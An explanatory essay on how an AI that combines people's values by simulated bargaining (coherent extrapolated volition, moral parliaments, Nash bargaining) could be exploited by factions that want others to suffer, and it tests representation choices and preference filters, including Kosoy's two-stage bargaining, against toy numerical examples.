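# Punitive factions in negotiated value aggregation: bargaining, moral parliaments and resistance to threats

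## What it means to combine values by negotiation

An AI that acts for many people will sometimes find that they want different things. Its designers then need a rule for turning many sets of wishes into one course of action, a task that economists and philosophers call aggregation. Some writers on AI safety think the rule should imitate a negotiation. The AI would estimate what each person or group values, calculate the deal they would strike, and carry it out, without the people having to negotiate themselves.

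Negotiation creates a problem when some participants want others to suffer. A punitive faction is a group that values the suffering of a person or group, its target, as deserved and for its own sake. If its members' wishes count in the negotiation like everyone else's, the faction might obtain the punishment it wants through bargaining, or use the prospect of punishment to extract something else.

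Designers who don't state a rule for combining values still end up using one. Developers already combine people's judgments when they train a model on human feedback, because raters compare the model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) describe this as an implicit form of collective choice. Somebody still has to decide who has standing, how to measure their preferences, and which procedure combines the results, and Baum and Slavkovik argue that each of these is a moral decision. A company that averages its raters' scores has decided how much a strong objection from a few of them should weigh, even if nobody there discussed it.

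### Adding utilities and bargaining over them

The formal proposals begin with utility, a number for how good an outcome is by one party's own standards. The numbers come from the party's choices between gambles. If Ann is indifferent between a quiet life and a coin toss between fame and ruin, the quiet life is halfway between fame and ruin on her scale. Her choices don't determine the scale's zero or unit, which can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

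The simplest way to combine such numbers is to add them and choose the outcome with the largest total. Suppose Ann and Ben have twelve hectares of land to divide, and each counts one unit of utility per hectare. If a split leaves some land over, one of them could have more without the other having less. The splits that use all twelve hectares make up the Pareto frontier, the outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. They all total twelve units, so addition can't decide between them. And if Ben restates his utilities at ten units per hectare, the total is largest when he gets all the land, although he wants it no more than before.

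In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the set of utilities the parties would have if talks failed. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the largest Nash product, which is the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If neither Ann nor Ben gets any land without a deal, and Ann gets x of the 12 hectares in the deal, the Nash product is x(12 − x). It is largest, at 36, when each gets six hectares, while a split of eight and four gives 32. Ben's new scale multiplies every product by ten, so the equal split still has the largest product.

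Now suppose Ann would keep four hectares if the talks failed, while Ben would still have nothing. The product becomes (x − 4)(12 − x), which peaks at x = 8. Ann gets two hectares more than before, although the land and both parties' wishes are unchanged. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) make the general point in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that a party that stands to gain little from agreement has a stronger bargaining position.

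They also use a weighted version, which raises each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. An extension of one of their examples shows how this version treats minorities. Two parties face three options, worth 1 and 0, 0.7 and 0.7, or 0 and 1 to them respectively. Lotteries between the options are possible, and failure to agree is worth zero to both. With equal weights, the sum and the product are both largest at the middle option. If the first party has nine-tenths of the weight, the weighted sum is largest when that party gets its favourite and the other gets nothing. The weighted product is largest at a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the first party's favourite and a one-third chance of the middle option, which is worth 0.9 to the first party and about 0.23 to the second.

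The standard solution, Nash's, maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The weaker party keeps something because the product would be zero if any party gained nothing. This will appeal to anyone who fears a tyranny of the majority, but it protects every minority with a seat, including one whose members want to see somebody in pain. One alternative is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

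### From extrapolated volition to a parliament

In AI, this idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. The strength and clarity of preferences would count as well as the number of people who held them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Blocking something was also to be easier than bringing it about. Part of the purpose was to give people alive today less reason to fight over who programs the AI, since it would take everyone's wishes into account.

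Yudkowsky hoped that the improvement would dissolve much of people's hatred. In one of his examples, Fred wants to murder Steve, but a Fred whose hatred had faded would be horrified by the wish, so the AI should leave it out. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this might fail. If only a fifth of humanity cared about kindness, the rest might vote for a rule that lets anyone with computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He called such an outcome a real possibility but still declined to write a bill of rights into the design, arguing that programmers who fix the result in advance have in effect taken over the world. His remaining safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and switch the machine off.

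The 2004 essay contains no formula for weighing one person's wishes against another's. One candidate comes from *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), which addresses a different problem, that of a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Bostrom imagined a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. For example, someone who gives 90% to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total happiness, would live selfishly for the most part but might donate some income to research on risks to humanity's survival. The few utilitarian delegates secure what matters most to them by conceding everything else.

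Yudkowsky later applied the idea of a moral parliament to people instead of theories. The Arbital page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says that a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should be able to stop it, because most people would gain little from the cruelty. But the same mechanism would favour a small group that strongly wanted the cruelty if most people had only weak feelings about it.

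Thomas Cederborg, whose *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* criticises this parliamentary design, found a worse case. Suppose the talks start from a lottery in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator, and 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else. If that hell is a hundred times as bad as the best future is good, the 1% can demand the entire future in exchange for not creating it. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the lottery as a starting point. The note attributes the lottery to Bostrom's original proposal, but in Bostrom's 2009 post the delegates only act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes.

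Greaves and Cotton-Barratt gave the bargaining idea a mathematical form. The journal version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), introduces the idea through Bostrom's parliament. For one person who is morally uncertain, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of weighted adding. Dale and Saad were more hopeful in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024), which sketches a parliamentary approach to AI alignment and suggests ways to develop and test it.

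Negotiated aggregation was a proposal in 2024 and probably still is in late 2026. This is an inference from the academic literature, and the AI companies' own documents would be better evidence. Training on human feedback, the practice Baum and Slavkovik described in 2025, combines people's judgments but involves no bargaining and has no disagreement point.

### How many people want endless punishment

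Survey evidence suggests that enough people hold such wishes for the worry to matter. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and co-authors, reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries and analyses the 1,084 who met its inclusion criteria. Between 11 and 14% of those analysed in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, met all three of these conditions: they agreed that if hell did not exist "we should create it" to punish all evil people forever, chose "forever" as the proper length of unbearable pain for the worst people, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it.

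The paper advises caution about its survey results because people answer abstract hypotheticals unreliably, the online samples do not represent the six countries, translation may have changed the meaning of the questions, and paid respondents often click through without much thought. Many respondents also contradicted themselves, so the paper counts only people who gave all three answers. On the hell question alone, agreement was 18 to 20% in the US and UK and 51 to 57% in the other four countries. The data from Pakistan were the weakest, as only 13% of respondents there met the criteria.

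Bargaining raises a further difficulty because the survey only counts how many people want the punishment. A negotiation depends on how much else each person would give up for it, and respondents give up nothing by ticking a box. The paper partly answers this by suggesting that, with a powerful enough AI, acting on a wish might become as quick and abstract as answering a questionnaire.

### One hundred punishers and one target

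An invented example specifies both how many people want to punish and how strongly they want it. A hundred punishers and one target all assign utility 0 to everyone being dead and 1 to life in a world without punishment. The AI can set the level of punishment, s, from 0 (none) to 5 (the most severe). Each punisher has utility 1 + 0.1s, and the target has utility 1 − s.

| Outcome | Each punisher | Target | Total for all 101 |
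|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No punishment (s = 0) | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| s = 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 110 |
| Full punishment (s = 5) | 1.5 | −4 | 146 |

At s = 1 the target is as badly off as if dead, and above that would rather die. The −4 at full punishment means the target would be indifferent between certain death and a gamble with an 80% chance of an unpunished life and a 20% chance of the full penalty.

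The punishers' 0.1 reflects a very strong wish to punish, even though it looks mild by comparison. Going from no punishment to full punishment raises each punisher's utility from 1 to 1.5. For that gain, a punisher would accept a risk of up to one in three that everyone dies, including the punishers.

Each unit of punishment costs the target 1 and brings the hundred punishers 10 between them, so the total climbs by 9 and addition leads straight to s = 5. With fewer than ten punishers the total would fall instead, and addition would lead to no punishment at all. (The sum also assumes that the step from death to ordinary life is equally large for everybody, which no one's choices can establish.)

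Requiring efficiency doesn't protect the target either. Every level of s from 0 to 5 is on the Pareto frontier, since lowering the punishment makes the punishers worse off. The power to refuse does limit the punishment. If the target dies when talks fail, no deal that needs the target's consent can go beyond s = 1. How far below 1 the deal settles depends on the bargaining rule, and a different disagreement point would change the limit.

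### Three sources of leverage

A faction can get the punishment it wants by offering something in return. Suppose a plot of land is worth 0.6 to the target and almost nothing to the punishers. If they offer it in exchange for the target's consent to s = 0.5, both sides gain by their own values. If the matter is decided by vote, the faction may not need the target's consent, because it can make its concessions to third parties who don't care what happens to the target. Bostrom describes the same kind of trade with approval when the delegates are utilitarians. The trade is honest because the punishers have a sincere punitive preference, meaning they would want the target to suffer even if wanting it brought them no concession.

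A threat, by contrast, is a commitment to harm someone in order to win a concession, not because the harm is wanted. Suppose a hundred people are indifferent to the target's pain, with utility 1 at every level of s, but announce that they will press for s = 5 unless the target hands over the land. The target's utility would fall from 1 to −4, so the target would give up almost anything to prevent this. If the threat succeeds, no punishment takes place, and an observer would see only a lopsided division of land. Some versions of bargaining theory let each side choose its threat before negotiations begin, then derive the settlement from those threats.

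Sincere punishers are better placed to make threats than people who are bluffing, because carrying out s = 5 would raise each of them from 1 to 1.5. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that people find fanatics' threats easier to believe than their promises, because everyone knows that fanatics think their enemies deserve punishment.

The last source of leverage is refusal. A party that rejects every agreement short of its full demand forces everyone to the disagreement point. In the running case, each punisher would then lose as much as the target, the whole difference between life and death, so threatening to refuse gives it leverage only if the others believe the threat. They might have reason to, because people who hold something sacred, as the fanaticism essay describes them, treat any trade-off as a betrayal, so no concession is large enough. Such people also fit the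 theory badly, because Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every party ranks gambles by expected utility, which means that a large enough chance of something good can make up for a small chance of something bad.

A faction can pursue punishment through trade, threats or refusal, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others. For instance, refusing to reward threats still lets a faction get the punishment it wants by offering concessions in return. The following sections take a designer's choices in order, beginning with who gets a seat, and test each against all three tactics.

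## Deciding who is represented

A party has a seat if the rule for combining people's wishes counts its utility directly. People without a seat can affect the result only if someone with a seat cares what happens to them.

### What a seat is worth

Nash bargaining considers only deals that leave every party at least as well off as at the disagreement point, so anyone with a seat is guaranteed at least that outcome. In the running case, where everyone dies if negotiations break down, this guarantee limits the punishment to s = 1 or below.

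Above that floor, having a seat protects the target much less. The Nash product has 101 factors, and as the punishment rises, a hundred of them grow while one shrinks. The punishers can't push the target below the floor, but they may push the target close to it.

Having a vote under plain majority rule does not guarantee a person even a minimum level of protection. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a hypothetical case in which 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Although the 49% can all vote, the majority would get its way, however weak its wish, under any rule that always picks the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote (the Condorcet criterion). *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* points out that in a parliament of billions, each person has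 a delegate but no meaningful say over which wishes about that person the AI adopts.

Without the target's seat, the Nash product has a hundred factors that all grow with s, so the rule selects s = 5 and the target ends up at −4. The punishers don't have to offer anything in return, because nobody in the negotiation objects.

Bystanders might object to the punishment. Suppose 1,000 of them have seats and the target's suffering slightly distresses each one, so that a bystander's utility is 1 − 0.01s. The first small increase in punishment helps the punishers exactly as much as it hurts the bystanders, since 100 × 0.1 equals 1,000 × 0.01. Beyond that, the bystanders' losses weigh more in the product, so the punishment stays at zero. With fewer bystanders, this protection weakens quickly.

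| Who has a seat besides the 100 punishers | Punishment level | Target's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | −4 |
| 600 bystanders | 5 | −4 |
| 800 bystanders | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| 900 bystanders | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 bystanders | 0 | 1 |
| One friend, with utility 1 − 0.3s | 3.2 | −2.2 |

Representing up to 633 bystanders makes no difference, even though each of them, to prevent full punishment, would accept a risk of up to one in twenty that everyone dies. Representing one close friend of the target limits the punishment to about 3.3, because the friend would rather die than see it go higher, and a seat rules out any deal that its holder considers worse than death. The bystanders' seats give them the same guarantee, but this does not protect the target, since even at s = 5 the bystanders are much better off than dead.

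### People who are likely to have no seat

Yudkowsky's proposal on Arbital would represent everybody alive when the AI starts, but not animals, the dead or any intelligent aliens. One reason is that including them might be a mistake, and the living could always decide to include them later. Another is that their wishes might be very strange. But Yudkowsky notes that the AI's builders could use both arguments to justify counting only themselves. The remaining argument is that living people's support matters because they can oppose the project or fight over it. Animals can't, though people who care about them can bargain on their behalf.

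But the need for support doesn't fully explain whom Yudkowsky includes. His proposal represents young children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, although neither group can support or oppose it. His reasons include that ignoring powerless living people seems unkind and that they will have to live in the future the AI creates. The second reason applies equally to a child born the day after launch or a digital mind created a year later.

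A comment on the Arbital proposal argues instead that equal weights are an odd choice if the aim is to give nobody a reason to fight, because they take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. Weights that followed existing power might be easier to agree on. But a deal between a few governments and companies could leave most living people unrepresented too, and the table above would then apply to any of them whom a represented faction hated.

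A practical reason to close the list at launch is that if every copy of a mind received a seat, a faction could gain influence by copying itself. A hundred punishers who each made one copy would double the number of bystanders needed to stop them, from 1,000 to 2,000.

Closing the list has its own drawback. Punishers could get around the target's seat by asking the AI to create a copy of the target, which would have no seat, and punish the copy instead. If the target cares no more about the copy than a bystander would, and the punishers find its suffering as satisfying as the target's, the bargain again settles at s = 5. The target has a seat throughout but might not object very strongly.

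Like the copy, future people and digital minds are protected only as far as the represented parties care about them. A parliament therefore doesn't remove Yudkowsky's old worry that an unkind majority might permit the torture of created minds. Arbital acknowledges that if the majority values the permission enough, a minority that strongly objects can't block it, even by using all its influence on that one issue.

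### Whether fanatics should have seats

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the case for including everyone before questioning it. Equal representation for all living people is fair, and an obvious arrangement to settle on when people can't agree on anything more complicated. People are also more likely to accept a result they had some part in. Including a wide range of views improves the chance of discovering the correct morality, if there is one, or otherwise of finding principles that survive criticism from many directions. A small group that reached the best view could still achieve a lot by trading with the rest.

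The essay casts doubt on extending these arguments to fanatics, defined as people who are absolutely certain, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means. Trade works when different values can share the same resources. People who care only about happiness and people who care only about wisdom could agree to create a society that is both happy and wise. No such mixture could satisfy both Nazis and Jews. A faction that wants to make its beliefs permanent and silence dissent is also unlikely to help anyone find better beliefs.

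Reflection may not make fanatics less extreme either. Some wish they were more devout and less forgiving, so Yudkowsky's extrapolation might make them more extreme. They may also reject the premise that learning more should change what they believe. Yudkowsky once argued that a terrorist group capable of building an aligned superintelligence would probably need enough humility to include the whole world's values in it. The essay's counterargument is that such a group could steal the technology without having that humility. The essay allows that someone might design a neutral way of learning that fanatics would accept, reasoning that if they are right, more knowledge can only confirm their beliefs.

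These points seriously weaken the claim that fanatics would help in the search for good values. They weaken the argument from fairness much less, because it never depended on anyone's contribution. Some punitive factions can also trade. The hundred punishers in the running case would gladly give up land to get half a unit of punishment, and this willingness is part of what makes them dangerous in a negotiation.

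Excluding fanatics also requires somebody to decide who they are. A reader commenting on the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia, in which between 500,000 and a million people died and which Western powers supported with encouragement and intelligence, and argues that confident worldviews presented as rational and benevolent can be dangerous too. People whom almost everyone now admires have also been called fanatics. Opponents of William Wilberforce, who led the British campaign against the slave trade, called him one, and in 1816 he accepted the description. A test based on the essay's survey would exclude at least one in ten of the respondents it analysed in every country.

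The most serious objection is that people who lose their seats also lose the guaranteed minimum that comes with them. Fanatics are obvious targets, because many people want to see the wicked suffer. In the survey, more than half of the respondents analysed said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7% or more. Even compassionate people can feel this wish. The fanaticism essay cites the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who is known for a compassionate view of human behaviour but has described a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, which he is adamant about never wanting to act on. If a hundred people wanted an excluded fanatic to suffer and nobody else objected, the rule would choose full punishment.

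Fanatics should probably keep their seats, but designers should limit what anyone can use a seat to obtain. The essay says that participation can be separated from influence, so a system could hear everyone and still forbid certain outcomes. It also warns that trying to strip fanatics of all power, whatever the consequences, could cause conflict.

### Filtering out extreme parties

A narrower proposal would remove only the parties whose values make agreement impossible. Nash bargaining needs at least one deal that every party prefers to a breakdown, and a single party can rule out every such deal. Suppose an absolutist with utility s − 4 joins the hundred punishers and the target. The absolutist would rather everyone die than accept a punishment below 4, and the target would rather die than accept one above 1. No level of punishment, or lottery between levels, is acceptable to both, so the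 talks fail and all 102 people die.

Among billions of parties, somebody will almost certainly hold views like this. Such a person need not be cruel. For example, some antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring people into existence, might prefer an empty world to any populated one.

Removing either the absolutist or the target would make a deal possible again, but the bargaining rule doesn't determine which one to remove, so somebody has to judge which of the two is unreasonable. The punishment can't go above 1 if the absolutist is removed, but it goes to 5 if the target is.

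One simple filter would remove anyone willing to accept a breakdown. In the original case, this would perversely keep all the punishers and remove the target. A punisher's utility never falls below 1, so the punishers prefer every level of punishment to a breakdown. The target, however, prefers death to any punishment above s = 1.

The filter would also remove altruists who fear extreme suffering. An altruist with utility 0.2 − s, for example, thinks a world without punishment is only slightly better than extinction and minds the target's pain as much as the target does. If this altruist had a seat and the target didn't, the punishment would settle at about 0.1. A milder filter might remove only the parties that prefer a breakdown to nearly every possible outcome. That could spare the target, who accepts a fifth of the range from 0 to 5, but the altruist accepts only a twenty-fifth of it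 and would still be removed first.

Yudkowsky's filter, described on Arbital, is based on how people would use power. The AI first works out what everyone would want after reflection, then whether the project's contributors would, on reflection, find the result too horrible to allow. The contributors can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, the AI starts again without the parts of people's reflective judgement that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare. If the contributors also reject the second result, the AI shuts down.

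Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that anyone who would override others, given the chance, has no good complaint when others override them. The argument has some force against would-be tyrants, but it is less clear that the filter would exclude a punitive faction, whose members might respect the wishes of everyone except one person. The contributors' vote might exclude the faction, unless they share its hatred or don't much care about the target.

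### Checking a seat by removing it

A designer can measure a seat's effect by running the procedure with and without it. In the case of the hundred punishers and the target, nearly all of the target's protection comes from the seat. When the target has a seat, the punishment is at most 1 and the target's utility is at least 0. Removing the seat raises the punishment to 5 and lowers the target's utility to −4.

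A small change is harder to interpret. With 1,000 bystanders present, the punishment is zero in both runs, but this depends on the bystanders' goodwill. If 370 of them stopped caring, the target without a seat would face full punishment. In a majority vote among the punishers and the target, the punishment is 5 in both runs because the target's vote cannot change the outcome. The designer therefore has to check how badly off the target is in each run as well as the difference between the runs.

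The same test works in reverse for people who were not represented. The designer could give a seat to the target's copy, or to a representative of people not yet born, and see whether the outcome becomes much better for the copy or for those people. If it does, the parties already represented were not protecting them.

Arbital discusses a risk of testing the real procedure on real people. Builders who see the result before the AI acts may be tempted to replace it with one they like better, but they may miss a disastrous error if they refuse to look. Tests on invented populations with known preferences, like this one of a hundred punishers and one target, would expose many of the same faults with much less temptation to interfere.

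## Deciding whether a wish for others to suffer should count

A designer can give punishers seats without counting everything they want. In the running case, each punisher's utility is 1 + 0.1s, where the 1 comes from the punisher's own life and the 0.1s from the target's suffering. If the designer deletes the 0.1s, every punisher has utility 1 at every level of punishment. Nobody with a seat then gains from hurting the target, and the target's own seat is enough to bring the punishment down to zero. The designer still has to justify the deletion and decide what else to delete.

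### The case for ignoring malice

John Harsanyi, an economist who built a utilitarian theory on people's preferences, filtered those preferences twice. According to Heath's *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* (1988), the first filter excludes choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement. That would remove some hatred, but not a calm and well-informed wish to see someone suffer. So in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) Harsanyi added a second filter, which excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice even when they are among a person's considered preferences. He argued that we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of spite. In his theory, malicious people remain members of the moral community, but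 their hostile preferences don't count.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between personal preferences, about what one has or does oneself, and external preferences, about what other people get. In one of his examples, healthy racists want scarce medicine to go to a white patient instead of a black patient who needs it more. If their wishes count, the black patient's chance of treatment depends on how much strangers respect black people. Dworkin also objected to counting kind external preferences. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer benefits from the admirers' preferences as well as his or her own, which Dworkin called a form of double counting.

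Ng (1999) makes a similar argument for adding up people's happiness instead of their preferences. The target's welfare is already in the sum, so adding other people's concern about it, kind or malicious, would count it several times. Ng's filter would remove a punisher's dispassionate belief that the target should suffer, but not the pleasure the punisher takes in the suffering, which is part of the punisher's own happiness. If the 0.1s measures pleasure, a hundred people's enjoyment still outweighs one person's pain.

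The double-counting argument seems weaker than Harsanyi's. In *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin that someone who wants a swimming pool for others is one person with one preference, and that ignoring it means not counting that person at all. The double-counting argument also applies equally to cruelty and kindness, so it can't explain why cruelty is worse. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill can, although it requires somebody to recognise malice.

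Dworkin doubted that a government could in practice separate people's preferences about their own lives from their preferences about other people's, because the two mix. A white student who wants white classmates has a preference about his or her own education, but only because of a view about other people. A punisher might likewise say, sincerely, "I can't live in peace while that person goes free." Dworkin's solution was to give individuals rights that hold whatever the majority prefers.

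In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin compared these two methods, which he called input filters and output filters. An input filter ignores certain wishes before the decision, and an output filter, such as a constitutional right, forbids certain results. In the running case, an output filter might forbid any s above 0. But the punishers would still want the target to suffer, and the bargain would favour any form of suffering that the prohibition did not cover. An input filter removes that pressure if it identifies the wish correctly.

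Goodin also argued that laundering preferences need not override people, because they often censor themselves when they choose for a group and wish they didn't have some of their desires. This argument works for someone ashamed of a revenge fantasy but not for a fanatic who is proud of their hatred, so the fanatic will reject any justification for filtering their wishes.

### Whether deserved punishment is an exception

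Retributivists, who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, can object that Harsanyi's list doesn't describe them, because they need not feel any spite. Kant wrote that even a society about to dissolve itself should first execute the last murderer in its prisons, although this would make no one safer or happier. Experimental economists draw a similar distinction. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes altruistic punishment, in which people punish someone for breaking a social norm, from the spite, envy or malice that leads people to pay to make others worse off.

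The shape of a party's utility gives some evidence of its motive. A retributivist who thinks the target deserves s = 2 should want the punishment to rise to 2 and object if it goes further. The hundred punishers want more at every level up to 5. A retributivist should also stop wanting the punishment on learning that the target is innocent. These tests would detect some malice presented as justice, but they wouldn't identify a person who honestly believes that the worst offenders deserve unlimited pain, as many of the survey respondents described earlier appear to.

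In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare tested a moral judgement by asking whether the person making it would accept it in the victim's position. Most Nazis would fail this test, but Hare imagined a fanatic who would agree to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. This fanatic is consistent and impartial in Hare's sense, so there is no obvious ground for calling his judgement mere malice. Hare's theory would have to side with him if his preference were strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare answered that this would take a preference of fantastic strength, and that real people's preferences are not that strong.

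That reassurance depends on there being few fanatics. Hare's comparison favours the target over a single punisher, but it favours the punishers when there are more than ten. In the running case, full punishment can therefore maximise the sum even if nobody's hatred is implausibly strong.

A better answer is to accept that retribution is a moral judgement but object to setting punishments by bargaining. The punishment a target deserves doesn't depend on how many people want it, but the result of a bargain does. When the target takes part in the bargaining and everyone dies if talks fail, the Nash solution sets the punishment at zero with ten punishers, about 0.5 with twenty and about 0.9 with a hundred, even though the target's guilt is the same each time. A retributivist who cares about desert should find this an absurd way to pass sentence, and should prefer a procedure that examines evidence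 and limits the punishment in advance.

The retributivist can reply that every moral view in a negotiation gets its influence this way. Opponents of animal cruelty also want to control what happens to others, and nobody proposes to exclude their wishes. This complaint is fair, and Dworkin's later essay *Do We Have a Right to Pornography?* (1981) answers only part of it. Dworkin argues that a theory giving everyone's wishes equal weight can't include a Nazi's preference that Jews' wishes count for less, because that preference contradicts the theory. This argument applies to people who think the target's interests don't matter, but not to a retributivist who thinks they do matter and that the target has forfeited some of them.

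A filter that removes retribution therefore takes a side in a moral dispute. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) treats combining moral preferences as a separate problem. It arises even in theories that base moral facts on what a group of idealised advisers would prefer, if those advisers disagree. A designer could likewise settle questions of desert separately from the division of resources. Until someone has a procedure for doing so, it seems better to leave retributive wishes out of the bargain, because a society can still punish an offender later, but an AI may be unable to undo years of undeserved pain.

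### What else a filter removes

Dworkin's broad filter is easier to apply because nobody has to judge motives, but it deletes every wish about other people's lives, including compassionate ones. In the earlier case, the target has no seat but 600 mildly sympathetic bystanders do. Without a filter, the punishment is 5. Harsanyi's filter deletes the punishers' wish and keeps the bystanders' sympathy, so the punishment is 0. Dworkin's filter deletes both, so every party has utility 1 whatever happens to the target, and the rule ranks no punishment and s = 5 equally.

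Compassion matters in ordinary cases too. Suppose a friend of the target can afford either a holiday, which would add 0.4 to the friend's utility, or a medical treatment for the target, which would add 0.2 to the target's. The friend cares enough about the target that the treatment would also add 0.5 to the friend's own utility, so both prefer the treatment. The broad filter removes the friend's concern for the target, which makes the Nash product 1.4 × 1 = 1.4 for the holiday and 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 for the treatment. The AI would therefore choose the holiday.

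### Bargaining twice

In a 2021 online discussion of an essay by Wei Dai, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, suggested a way to keep compassion without giving punishers the same power. Kosoy had said that a reasonable way of combining values should at least give everyone a private utopia, in which nobody could simulate another living person without consent. Dai asked why bargaining would produce that rule. If a large bloc of people wanted to simulate one person to punish them, and few others objected, the parties might agree to protect everyone except that person.

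Kosoy's answer was to bargain twice. The first bargain uses utilities that Kosoy alters with a "denosing operator", named after nosy preferences, which are preferences about other people's lives. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining human preferences, covers nosy preferences alongside a paradox that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. In one version, a prude and a neighbour each own a racy novel. The prude dislikes reading it, but minds the neighbour reading it even more. The neighbour enjoys reading it, but would get more pleasure from making the prude read it. If each controls only his or her own reading, only the neighbour reads, although both would prefer that only the prude did.

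Kosoy's operator works on a description of the world in three parts. For person i, let xᵢ be that person's experiences, x₋ᵢ the experiences of everyone else with a seat, and y everything else anyone cares about. The altered utility is

Dᵢuᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y).

Here x′ ranges over all the experiences that the other represented people could have. The formula gives the utility i would have if those people's experiences were exactly as i would like, with i's own life and the rest of the world held fixed. The parties first bargain over these altered utilities, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. The AI then calculates each party's real utility from the resulting deal, and those values become the disagreement point for a second bargain over the real utilities.

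In Sen's case, the first bargain lets the neighbour read and spares the prude. The second lets them swap, because both gain.

In the running case, each punisher's altered utility is calculated as if the target were at s = 5, so it is 1.5 whatever really happens. The operator does not change the target's utility of 1 − s, because it concerns the target's own experience. The Nash product is therefore 1.5¹⁰⁰ × (1 − s), which is largest at s = 0. Everyone's real utility there is 1, and the second bargain starts from that point. Any punishment would take the target below 1, and the target can refuse it. If a punisher rejects every deal in the second bargain, the outcome stays at s = 0 and no one is punished.

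The second bargain also restores the friend's concern for the target. In the first, the friend's altered utility assumes that the target has already had the treatment, so it is 1.9 with the holiday and 1.5 without. The product of the two utilities is 1.9 for the holiday and 1.8 for the treatment, so the friend provisionally gets the holiday. This gives the friend a real utility of 1.4 and the target 1. The treatment would give them 1.5 and 1.2, so they switch to it in the second bargain.

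The target can also agree to be punished in exchange for something it values. Suppose a plot of land is worth 0.6 to the target and 0.02 to each punisher. The first bargain leaves the land with the punishers, because there are a hundred of them. In the second, they give it to the target in exchange for a punishment that lowers the target's utility by about 0.596. Overall, the target's utility rises from 1 to about 1.004, and nearly all the benefit of the trade goes to the punishers. If each punisher valued the land at less than about 0.0056, the first bargain would give it to the target, and the punishers would have nothing to offer in exchange for consent.

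Kosoy also expected the procedure to reduce the need to remove people with extreme views. The absolutist described earlier, with utility s − 4, made any deal with the target impossible. In the first bargain, the absolutist's altered utility is always 1, which is better than death, so an agreement becomes possible. But the outcome is s = 0, which gives the absolutist a real utility of −4, worse than death. A seat now guarantees a result that its holder will find at least as good as death only if the holder's complaints concern their own life.

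Some extreme views concern y, which the operator leaves fixed. For these, Kosoy suggested an amplified version that also imagines y as the person would like it. Another participant pointed out that if this version applied to everyone, the first bargain would have no basis for choosing y, and that applying it to anyone willing to risk a breakdown might silence altruists who worry about extreme suffering. Kosoy was content to apply it to people who would truly rather see everyone dead than allow any suffering, and thought there were few of them.

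### Copies, pointers and merged minds

The same participant raised a more serious problem. A punisher might want to experience the target's suffering in every detail, as part of the punisher's own life. To produce that experience, the AI might have to run a suffering copy of the target. The operator protects each person's wishes about their own experiences, so it would protect this wish and treat the target's objection as nosy.

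In the running case, let c be the suffering of the copies, from 0 to 5. Each punisher has utility 1 + 0.1c, and the target, who minds the copies' pain as much as his or her own, has utility 1 − c. In a single ordinary bargain, the target could refuse anything above c = 1. In Kosoy's first bargain, the target's altered utility is calculated as if the punishers were having harmless experiences, so it is always 1. Nothing then restrains the punishers, who get c = 5. The procedure is meant to protect the target, but it leaves the target worse off than the single bargain would, because the second bargain starts with the target at −4 and the target can improve on that only by offering the punishers something to stop.

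Letting the target control the copy has the opposite fault, because someone who wanted to experience Hitler's suffering would instead have to experience Hitler's fantasies coming true.

Kosoy replied that a rigorous solution would need a version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's theory of how an agent can have preferences about which computations the physical world is running. An operator built on that theory would exclude the running of other people's minds from the scope of a person's altered utility. Almost any experience would then satisfy the wish to watch the target suffer, because it could count as the target's suffering in the calculation. No one would actually deceive the punisher, since this imagined satisfaction only sets the starting point for the second bargain. However, the theory in its existing form can't express a wish that a computation should not run, such as the wish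 that no one simulate torture. Kosoy admitted that this flaw was bigger than the problem under discussion.

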